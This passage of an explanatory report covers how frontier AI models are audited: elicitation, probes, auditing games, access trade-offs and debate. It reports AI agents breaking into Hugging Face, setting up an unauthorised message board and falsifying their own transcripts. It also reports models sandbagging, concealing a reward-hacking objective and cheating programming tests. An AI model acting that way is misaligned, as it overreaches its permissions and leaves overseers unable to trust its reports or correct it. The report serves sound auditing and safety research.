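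Models can now also contribute to the error. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which frontier models could reliably tell tests from real use, and some reasoned about how to respond strategically. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, an elicitor who assumes it is trying will underestimate what it can do. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to look for sandbagging and for signs that a model has seen the test before. They suggest planting distinctive "canary" data among the questions so that an auditor can later find out whether a developer has trained on them.

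The number of attempts limits what even a skilled elicitor can conclude. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If an evaluator makes ten independent attempts, the chance of seeing no success is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With 100 attempts, it falls to 0.6%. Even after 100 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate that low still matters, because an attacker who can run the model thousands of times needs it to work only once. If the 100 attempts all used nearly the same instructions, they were not really independent, and the evidence is weaker than these figures imply.

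Replication, in which a second team reruns a developer's test, often reveals problems of this sort. The Frontier Model Forum mentions models whose scores shift with small changes of wording, scoring methods with hidden biases, and settings that control how random a model's answers are. It also says that people who combine strong elicitation skills with deep knowledge of a domain "remain scarce". In practice, a machine-learning researcher and a biologist often have to work together, and their success depends on how well they explain things to each other. The biologist has to recognise when an answer is almost correct, and the researcher has to know that this is a reason to keep trying to get a correct one.

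The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published guidance that would at least make weak elicitation easier to detect. The institute asks evaluators to report each test separately and describe the elicitation they did, so that readers can judge how hard the evaluators tried.

### Records, internals and security

Agents that work for hours leave long records of the commands they ran, the results they got and, where the developer allows it, their chains of thought. An auditor needs some software engineering to follow these records, and often some computer security, because a harmful command can look routine. Auditors also need the methods social scientists use to analyse interviews and newspapers. To say how often agents deceived someone, an auditor has to define deception, apply the definition consistently to thousands of passages, and check that a second reader would agree. Otherwise, a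 few vivid quotations can be mistaken for typical behaviour.

Inspecting a model's internals comes closest to pure machine-learning research. The activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers, and a common way to interpret them is to train a probe, a small program that predicts from the activations whether, for example, the model is lying. The probe may learn to detect something else instead, such as a topic that came up more often in the examples of lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that existing lie detectors systematically fail on some types of lie. An auditor who doesn't know this could report that a model is honest when it is telling a kind of lie that wasn't in the probe's training examples.

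Security is the most mature of the skills on the list, except where the attacks are specific to AI. One such attack is data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. A conventional security tester may never look at that data, and an evaluator who tests the finished model may never ask who had access to the data.

Auditors also have to secure their own systems, because deep access to a developer's secrets makes them targets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that outsiders had tried to get into its systems in two notable incidents earlier in the year. In one, in March, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models. METR investigated with its security consultants and believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle confidential material before a developer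 gives them any. This is reasonable, but it favours organisations that can afford consultants.

### Interviews and conclusions

Some facts about a company, such as whether anyone felt able to object to a release, are mostly unwritten, so auditors have to learn them by interviewing employees. Machine-learning training does little to develop this skill. An interviewer has to choose whom to speak to (managers will often suggest the most presentable people), avoid leading questions, and compare people's answers with each other and with the documents. The answers are also hard to interpret. For example, a survey researcher presented with the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported would first have asked how often people overestimate their own output.

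The last step is to decide what conclusions the evidence supports. The Forum lists some mistakes that reviewers find in safety arguments, including circular reasoning, selective use of favourable results, and treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Auditors who are weak at elicitation make that last mistake on a smaller scale when they assume a model lacks a capability because they failed to elicit it. Safety engineers in older industries have experience finding flaws in safety arguments. Financial auditors are used to recording what they examined, what they could not examine and why. Brundage and colleagues want a report to give the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with the auditor's reservations, and the reasoning behind them. They also want records detailed enough for a second auditor to repeat the work.

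The company gets a chance to correct factual errors before publication, and the auditor needs judgement to handle its comments fairly. Companies find real mistakes in drafts, but they also have an interest in softer wording. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping a record of the company's objections so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

### Three statements of what an auditor needs

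The Frontier Model Forum, Brundage and colleagues, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, have each listed the skills auditors should have. The lists differ because each group has a different kind of audit in mind.

The Forum's requirements vary with the kind of check. Someone replicating a test needs to understand how AI models are built, know the domain and be comfortable with statistics. Someone reviewing a test's design needs to know evaluation science and the domain, but doesn't have to run anything. For an open-ended assessment, in which outsiders bring their own methods, the Forum adds elicitation and threat modelling, which means working out who might do harm and how. Someone testing safeguards needs experience of attacking them. A chemist is useful here because the same compound can be written in several notations, and a filter may recognise only one.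 Every description includes domain knowledge. None mentions interviewing or the study of organisations, because the Forum covers only tests and the arguments built on them, and excludes broader auditing and legal compliance.

Brundage and colleagues treat the company as the subject of the audit. They say auditors need, at minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for subjects such as biological or nuclear weapons. The main addition to the Forum's list is governance, which covers how a company makes decisions and who can stop a release.

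The Center's guidelines, which Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues wrote for policymakers in 2026, cover the widest range of harms. Jefferson Public Radio reports that their list of experts includes specialists in cybersecurity, mental health, biased outputs and physical safety. They would also have auditors examine the incentives inside AI companies, which might mean checking whether promotions depend on launching products on time. An economist or a sociologist of organisations would be better at this than most machine-learning researchers. O'Shaughnessy also warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. If he is right, auditors need more diplomatic skill for a legally required audit than for a voluntary one.

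The Center's position is closer to that of Brundage and colleagues than it appears. Brundage and colleagues don't include mental health in their list of minimum skills, but they want audits to cover risks including addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which nobody could assess properly without knowing something about mental health. The larger disagreement is with the Forum. A few machine-learning researchers, a biologist and a security specialist could do most of what the Forum describes, but they would not be equipped to judge whether a company's safety committee has any real power.

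### The lead auditor

No small team has all of these skills, and Brundage and colleagues don't expect any one organisation to have them all, at least in the near to medium term. They propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, assessments, conclusions and report, and hire specialist subcontractors for the parts it can't do itself.

For the claim about biological weapons, the lead would agree the criteria with the company, then bring in a biosecurity group to write the tasks and an evaluation group to do the elicitation. Penetration testers would check whether an outsider could steal a version of the model without safeguards. A law or accounting firm might examine whether the company followed its own release policy. "Flow-down" terms would pass the lead's obligations, such as confidentiality, on to each subcontractor. The organisations could also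 form a consortium.

Errors are most likely where one specialist's work ends and another's begins. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that has already hired a separate firm to test its networks. They insist that the lead auditor still see that firm's findings, because otherwise each side may assume the other has covered data poisoning. The lead also has to notice when a specialist's result doesn't support the conclusion that the report draws from it. A biosecurity group might find that the model gave poor advice, and only someone who understands elicitation would ask whether the group had used the version that refuses such questions.

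Subcontracting reduces the number of skills the lead auditor needs but makes the remaining ones more important. A large accounting firm knows how to manage many subcontractors and keep the files in order, but it may not recognise weak elicitation. A small evaluation group is more likely to recognise it but may not know how to run such a large project. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the two could work together, and they leave open which should lead. They also note that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work. One remedy they mention is to make lead auditors sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

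### Three people at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows several of these skills in use under considerable pressure. It was narrower than an audit because it was meant to answer a few questions about how the agents behaved, and checking OpenAI's own account of the incident was outside its scope.

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR, which makes this a very small version of the lead-auditor arrangement. OpenAI agreed the terms with both organisations, and Greenblatt (2026) describes the work as a joint investigation by the two in a post on Redwood's site that has the same title as the report. Because there was only one team and one report, Redwood's involvement should not count as a second, independent check.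 METR was unpaid, as usual, but the team had free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- what happened, in what order
- how the agents reasoned
- whether they took steps to conceal what they did
- whether they worked together
- whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed

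OpenAI asked for the last of these. The scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive the break-in was, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how OpenAI planned to prevent a repeat.

The visit was supposed to last two days, and OpenAI later invited the team back for two more two-day visits. The investigators received agents' transcripts with complete chains of thought, along with the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues cite this last restriction as evidence of how little authority outside auditors have. It seems to be weaker evidence of that because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers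 couldn't use it either. Either way, nobody could test whether the model would behave that way again.

### 490 items an hour

The message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 person-hours, so to read everything, each would have had to read about 490 items an hour, or one every seven seconds, with no time for interviews or writing. In practice there was even less time, because the full contents of the board arrived only late on the last day of the first visit.

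The transcripts were longer still. They numbered about 1,300 by the end, and many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at an ordinary pace. In 144 hours the whole team could have read fewer than three transcripts of a million tokens each.

Even counting the messages took some engineering. The raw data contained about 1.2 million relevant entries because the agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the number of messages about seventeenfold. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time, then tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The typical error was 12 seconds, though the worst was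 about nine hours. They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions as an outside check.

The team used random sampling to check how complete their set of transcripts was. For the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those.

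Three out of 15 is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 48%. Even with so small a sample, this suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI then searched more carefully and found six of the 15 authors, and with a larger sample of around 300 messages it put the share at roughly 30%. Before the third visit, it assembled a much fuller set of transcripts using a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. When the investigators repeated the test on this set, they could attribute 99 of 100 random messages to an agent whose transcript they had. They conclude that these agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than a sample of 100 can establish alone, because the confidence interval starts just below 95%.

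Checking for completeness changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The team learned only during the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report would have omitted the falsification, and the team could not have known it was missing.

AI did nearly all the reading. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript twelve times, looking each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or considering whether to alert a human. For each passage it flagged, the model wrote an explanation and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote summaries, which the investigators used to decide what to examine themselves. OpenAI eventually let them process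 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit.

Several of the headline figures come from this procedure. An AI classified about 700 agents as having joined the attack, and no person counted them. The team found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and expects the real number to be somewhat higher because the search missed some cases they already knew about. The results also depended on definitions. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, while earlier, looser definitions gave around 50%. People who sort interview answers into categories face the same problem.

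Human attention was still scarce even with AI's help. The AI produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the output. They caught errors in it, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data. The assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and the team says it could not rule out that the assistant had misled it. Using such tools clearly takes skill. The investigators had to write precise instructions, design checks that didn't rely on the model's own account of its work, and notice when a fluent summary had missed the point.

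Writing the report took about as much care as the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited the public version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators marked their paraphrases and tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that would show where it had cut something. They repeatedly write that OpenAI "stated" a fact they had not been able to confirm, a habit that an experienced financial auditor would recognise. They also admit that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

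The investigation is good evidence that three capable researchers with powerful tools can reconstruct a very complicated event in six days. It is much weaker evidence that such a team could carry out a full audit, because most of the topics it excluded call for other specialists. Assessing the extent of the break-in requires security engineers, and judging OpenAI's plans to prevent another requires people who know how organisations fail to carry out their plans. According to The Decoder, METR said before the report came out that a full investigation should also try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and that this could take weeks or months. That work would need people who have trained large models.

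## Can access, data and computing power make up for missing skill?

Few people have the skills to audit a frontier model, so it would help if less skilled auditors could compensate with deeper access, more data or more computing power. Researchers have measured how far these resources can replace one another, at least in simple cases, but they have much less evidence on whether any of them can replace skill.

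A skilled auditor without access may fail because the evidence isn't in anything the auditor can see. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to accept or reject loan applications, and wants to look fair. When an auditor submits an application that the model would reject, the bank returns the model's answer to a different application, one that the model accepted. The auditor sees only the word "accept" and can't tell that it was the answer to another application.

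Full access gives an auditor far too much material to examine without some idea of what might be wrong. It takes skill to guess at a fault, work out what trace it would leave, and recognise that trace.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one with human teams for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Marks also worked on, summarises the game. The hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its developers want. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it without knowing beforehand what they were looking for.

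Goyal and colleagues cite the same game as evidence about access. They say a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team with only API access did not.

This is weak evidence, because there were so few teams. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The teams also had different members, so the API team may have failed because it was less skilled, not because it had less access. Running the game again with the same players wouldn't settle the question, because they now know the answer. The game does show that people with enough access can find an objective that a model has learned to hide, but not how much access they needed or how much of their success came from skill.

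According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was also not enough in the sandbagging game that Taylor, Black and colleagues ran with teams of three or four people (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

### The argument over black-box access

Before there was much experimental evidence, people argued about access mostly from principle. In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's draft AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated. When the paper was written, outside audits of the leading models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, mainly black-box.

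They give three reasons not to rely on such audits. A model can receive so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they will tend to miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Auditors also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so they may not know which is preventing harm. Finally, a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

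White-box access lets an auditor use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output, to search for attacks systematically instead of trying one phrase after another. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities it has but doesn't normally display. An auditor who also has documents and training data can trace a fault to the decision that caused it. To limit the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on a model but not copy its weights.

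Three of the paper's 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from deeper access. The larger weakness is that the paper mainly shows what each kind of access makes possible, but an auditor who has access to a model's gradients may still find nothing with them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it works on models of any design, is easy to repeat, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, a question Cen later took up with Goyal and Ho.

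### How to measure an exchange between resources

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published a seven-step method that treats access, data and computing power as resources an auditor might have more or less of. The steps are easiest to follow for one task, detecting lies.

1. Choose what the auditor has to find out, in this case whether a language model's reply is a lie.
2. Choose a measure of success. For lies it is the AUROC, which is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.
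3. Build a probe to stand in for the auditor. The probe is a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor could see and learns from labelled examples to give the right answer.
4. List the resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test a probe for every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different designs of probe and keep the best score for each combination, so that a bad design doesn't make a resource look useless.
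7. Draw the level curves, which join all the combinations that give the same score.

P(a, n, p) is the best score that a probe reaches with access a, n examples and p parameters. The level curve for a score of 0.9 consists of every combination for which P(a, n, p) = 0.9, much as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. If one point on the curve has deep access and little data, and another has shallow access and a lot of data, an auditor can trade one for the other and keep the same score. If the curve runs parallel to the data axis, more data doesn't change the score. P is only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because somebody may come up with a better probe.

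Auditors could not use this method during a real audit because it requires every level of access to the model and the correct answer to every question. Its purpose is to find general patterns that negotiators can use when deciding what an auditor should get.

### Three tasks with three different answers

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
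| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | From the decision alone to all three hidden layers | From the decision alone to all three hidden layers | From the reply text to hidden layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
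| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and a larger probe | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a model's input and output, and access to it means seeing its activations.

For fairness, seeing inside the model hardly helped. It reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's decisions, so the auditor mainly needs to see enough decisions.

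The manipulation task is a small version of the bank example. Goyal and colleagues had the imaginary developer substitute an input that reversed the model's decision but was otherwise hard to distinguish from the original. A probe given only the decision scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size or how much data it had. On average, access to the model's raw score raised the probe's score by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost. More data also helped, up to about 100 queries per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the decision.

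The lies came from existing records in which someone had asked a model whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. In some cases, they had also told the model to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction to deceive. The hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger scored at most 0.035 higher.

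### One exchange in numbers

Three combinations have nearly the same score for Mistral, the smallest of the four language models. Each score is an average over 64 runs with the largest probe.

| What the auditor sees | Transcripts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The reply and a summary of how probable the model found its words | 3,000 | 0.883 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 180 | 0.884 |
| The same, plus four hidden layers | 100 | 0.885 |

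The auditor performs about equally well at these three points, since differences of a thousandth are well within the noise. With access to one hidden layer, the auditor needs only 180 transcripts instead of 3,000. A company that refuses to open that layer could therefore offer about 17 times as much data and leave this auditor no worse off. Three more layers save only another 80 transcripts, so they are much less worth negotiating over.

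Extra data doesn't always make up for a lack of access to a model's hidden layers. On Qwen, a probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.983 with just 100 transcripts, while a probe without access reached only 0.884 with 3,000. Averaged over all four models, probes without access still scored slightly lower with 3,000 transcripts (0.90) than probes with access to one layer did with 100 (0.92). A rule about access that suits one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

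All of these scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With access to every layer and 3,000 transcripts, probes averaged 0.99 on that kind and only 0.67 on others. In one new setting, where a model answered a multiple-choice question wrongly because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Once a probe had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts slightly lowered its average score on unfamiliar lies, plausibly because it was learning quirks of its training examples. Larger probes improved scores by about 0.03.

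Choosing which lies to train on therefore matters far more than the differences in the table above, and that choice depends on the auditor's judgement.

### What the later results do to the 2024 argument

The manipulation results strongly support Casper and colleagues, who had warned that a developer could doctor the answers to an auditor's questions. In this experiment, a probe given only the answers could not detect the doctoring at all. The results on lies also support them, but most of the benefit came from access to a single hidden layer. Developers may welcome this, since it is much less than full white-box access. The fairness results count against Casper and colleagues' view, because an auditor with enough queries had little need to see inside the model.

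*AuditBench* complicates the argument further. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They had an AI agent investigate each version with different tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. One of them removes the chat format and has the model continue a wide variety of plain-text openings supplied by a second AI.

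White-box tools did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models that had gone through the more effective training against confession. In one model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, audits found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, in eight and 14 with two white-box tools, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

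These black-box tools don't look inside the model, but they need more access than a chat window gives, so an outside auditor may need the developer to enable them. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, and a better investigator might learn more from the internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also say that how researchers package a tool for the agent matters as much as the underlying technique, though they think packaging may matter less as agents become more capable.

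According to the paper, having a useful tool often didn't help because the agent used it badly, followed false leads from it, or didn't understand what it had found. In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic version of the plain-text tool, the agent never tried it. In another case, one model being audited had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A white-box tool gave the agent a good clue by picking up activity related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A person with the same clue and no experience of how models cheat might well have done the same.

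*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) suggests that queries alone are sometimes enough to find a model's flaws. An AI auditor that could only query medical prediction models found the planted flaw in 96% of runs. Giving it the weights as well, which the researchers tried for two neural networks, added little. But the flaws were large, and the researchers had told the auditor which three kinds to look for, so it did not have to guess what might be wrong, which is much of an auditor's skill.

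### Skill with the access held constant

The experiments by Goyal and colleagues don't vary skill. Trained probes replace human auditors, and the researchers make the decisions that require judgement, such as what to look for and how to measure it. The researchers also supply correctly labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have.

They also measure computing power narrowly, by the size of the probe, and even the largest probe was tiny. Auditors use most of their computing power to run models, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they had an AI read the agents' transcripts. The finding that a bigger probe barely helps to detect manipulation or lies doesn't show how valuable that kind of work is.

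A direct test of skill would give auditors with different amounts of experience the same access. The nearest studies were designed for other purposes. In one, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety examined records of research projects. A researcher had carried out some of the projects honestly and deliberately led others to a false conclusion. The auditors had the final report, code, results and logs of the work. They could use AI assistants, rerun the experiments and spend as much on computing as they liked, but they had only 90 minutes of their own working time for each project.

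They did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.77). On average, they fully identified a given act of sabotage 17% of the time, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 acts. Full access, AI help and unlimited computing power were not enough in the time available.

These overall scores don't establish that the auditors lacked skill. They don't show whether the more experienced auditors did better than the rest, and the task may have been too hard for anyone to do in 90 minutes.

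*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes an earlier and much smaller study that compared people with different levels of experience. Six employees of a technology company spent half an hour looking for failures with the same auditing tool. Three tested a question-answering bot, and those with more experience of AI found more failures. The other three tested a program that classifies the sentiment of a text, and their results showed no such pattern. With only three people, chance alone would rank them in order of experience about one time in six, so the first result is very weak evidence that experience helps.

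Better tools don't help everyone equally. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), 71 auditors tried to make a model fail, with and without AI assistance. The assistance raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 auditors had no success either way. Some were probably unlucky, since successes were rare for everybody. Others may not have known what to try, in which case the assistance did not make up for their lack of skill.

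Using several auditors can also help compensate for the limits of each one. In the sabotage study, a single auditor scored 21.9% on average for identifying what the researcher had done, with half credit for a partial answer. Taking the better of two auditors' answers for each act of sabotage raised the score to 33.9%, and taking the best from all three to six auditors of a project raised it to 47.0%. But achieving these gains in practice would require someone to pick out the correct diagnosis from conflicting reports. The auditors often had little confidence in their own correct answers and listed wrong ones beside them, so whoever combined the reports would need better judgement than the auditors themselves.

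## Can people check work beyond their own expertise?

Whoever combines several auditors' reports has to judge work they may not have been able to do themselves. Regulators, company boards and judges are often in this position, and they usually manage by asking good questions. Frontier AI makes this harder. Outside checkers generally know less about a model than its builders do, as in most technical fields, but an AI system can also work faster than anyone can read, or know more about the subject than the people checking it, including its builders. Training and regular contact with builders can narrow the gap between outsiders and builders, but they do much less to narrow the gap between people and AI, so researchers have proposed using AI to help with the checking.

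### Talking physics without doing it

In the mid-1990s Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began spending time with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. By the end of the decade he was joining in their technical conversations, though he couldn't perform their experiments or work through the mathematics, as American Scientist noted in a review of a book he wrote with Robert Evans. Collins called this interactional expertise, which is enough command of a field's language to question and judge its practitioners without being able to do their work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise.

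In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) base the idea of interactional expertise on a separation between language and practice. A community needs both, because its language grows out of what its members do. But Collins and Evans argue that an individual can come to understand the practice by talking to practitioners for long enough. The strongest version of their claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that the best interactional experts would be indistinguishable from practitioners in any test that uses only language.

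Researchers test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, a relative of Alan Turing's test for machines, described in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016). A judge who belongs to a group sends questions to another member, who answers naturally, and to an outsider, who pretends to belong. If the judge can't reliably tell them apart, the outsider probably has interactional expertise. Judges with normal colour vision did no better than chance at spotting colour-blind people who were pretending to see colours, presumably because colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports the same general pattern. Judges couldn't distinguish practitioners from people who had thoroughly absorbed a group's language, but they could pick out people who hadn't.

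Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, but only after nearly a decade of immersion and under rules that favoured him. The judges could not ask mathematical questions or personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited the dialogues to remove obvious stylistic clues. The ban on mathematics matters for auditing because an entire dispute may be about whether a curve fitted to small models will hold for a large one.

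Critics have challenged the idea of interactional expertise on several grounds. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, objected that Collins had put activists, journalists and some science administrators into a single category, and that he misunderstood the body's role in expertise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who debated the issue with both sides in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), held that people become experts through practice. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, instead called for a broader concept that more people could satisfy. Collins and Evans resist this because they fear a "lite" version, which people could invoke to claim a say in technical disputes without showing that they know enough.

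Ribeiro and Lima object that the result of an imitation game depends as much on the judge as on the pretender. A judge who knows how the other group thinks can ask questions that catch its members out. Colour-blind judges, for example, know that other people wrongly assume colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamps. Collins and Evans, who describe this criticism in their reply to it, now accept that all three players affect the result. So a regulator may convince a company's engineers only because those engineers are poor at thinking up hard questions.

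### A regulator questions a developer

An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, shows what interactional expertise is good for. Barish was responsible for building gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long, and his team had a 40-metre prototype. Collins, relying on a disaffected LIGO scientist named Bob Spero, suggested that the team didn't yet understand the sources of noise well enough. Barish replied that the team had already reduced the noise in the prototype to the necessary level, and that making the new detectors 100 times as long would provide the remaining hundredfold gain in sensitivity.

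This sounds decisive, and most people who had followed the explanation so far would not know what to say next. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. He then asked whether some of the noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, although he considered such noise a matter of hard, boring work, not a fundamental obstacle.

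Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a safeguard will work on its new model because it worked on a smaller one, and that the two differ only in size. A regulator with interactional expertise might ask whether the smaller model could use a command line, as the new one can, and whether some failures appear only when a model has tools. The developer would probably have to admit that such failures are possible. The regulator would have exposed an untested assumption, but would still need someone who can run the test to find out whether the assumption is wrong and how much that would matter.

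Collins and Evans similarly write that Collins's interactional expertise did not entitle him to a say in the physics, because he belonged to a different community from the scientists. They also say it was futile for him to try later to work out some principles of data analysis for himself.

Collins's best question came from an unhappy insider, so a regulator who speaks only to the people a company puts forward will probably miss a lot. Collins also kept talking to physicists for years, and he and Evans suspect that interactional expertise fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with practitioners. They accept that people learn faster when they can watch the work as well as hear about it. This is an argument for placing officials inside companies, as embedded evaluators are. But few agencies could spare anyone for a decade, and methods for building models change much faster than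 that.

### Letting two AIs argue

Even the people who build AI models may not be able to follow everything their models do. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which is right.

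In a debate, the opposing debater has a strong incentive to point out the flaw in a bad answer, so the judge doesn't have to find it. If one debater claims that a program of 10,000 lines is safe, the other can name a single line that it says leaks passwords, and the judge then has to understand only that line and the reply. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. AI-written critiques apply much the same idea with only one side arguing. A model lists the faults in a piece of work, and a person checks the list instead of all of the work.

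Either method can fail because of the judge's weaknesses. People tend to accept arguments that fit what they already believe, and an AI rewarded for winning may learn to exploit this tendency, a problem researchers call judge hacking.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of experiments before 2025. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate when the judges lacked full access to the information. In a 2023 experiment where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In 2024, debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the text, but when everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat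 having the judge answer without one.

The comparison with consultancy also depended on the consultant's task. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the experimenters gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, and many human judges answered incorrectly because it obscured the relevant evidence.

### What debates did for 507 people

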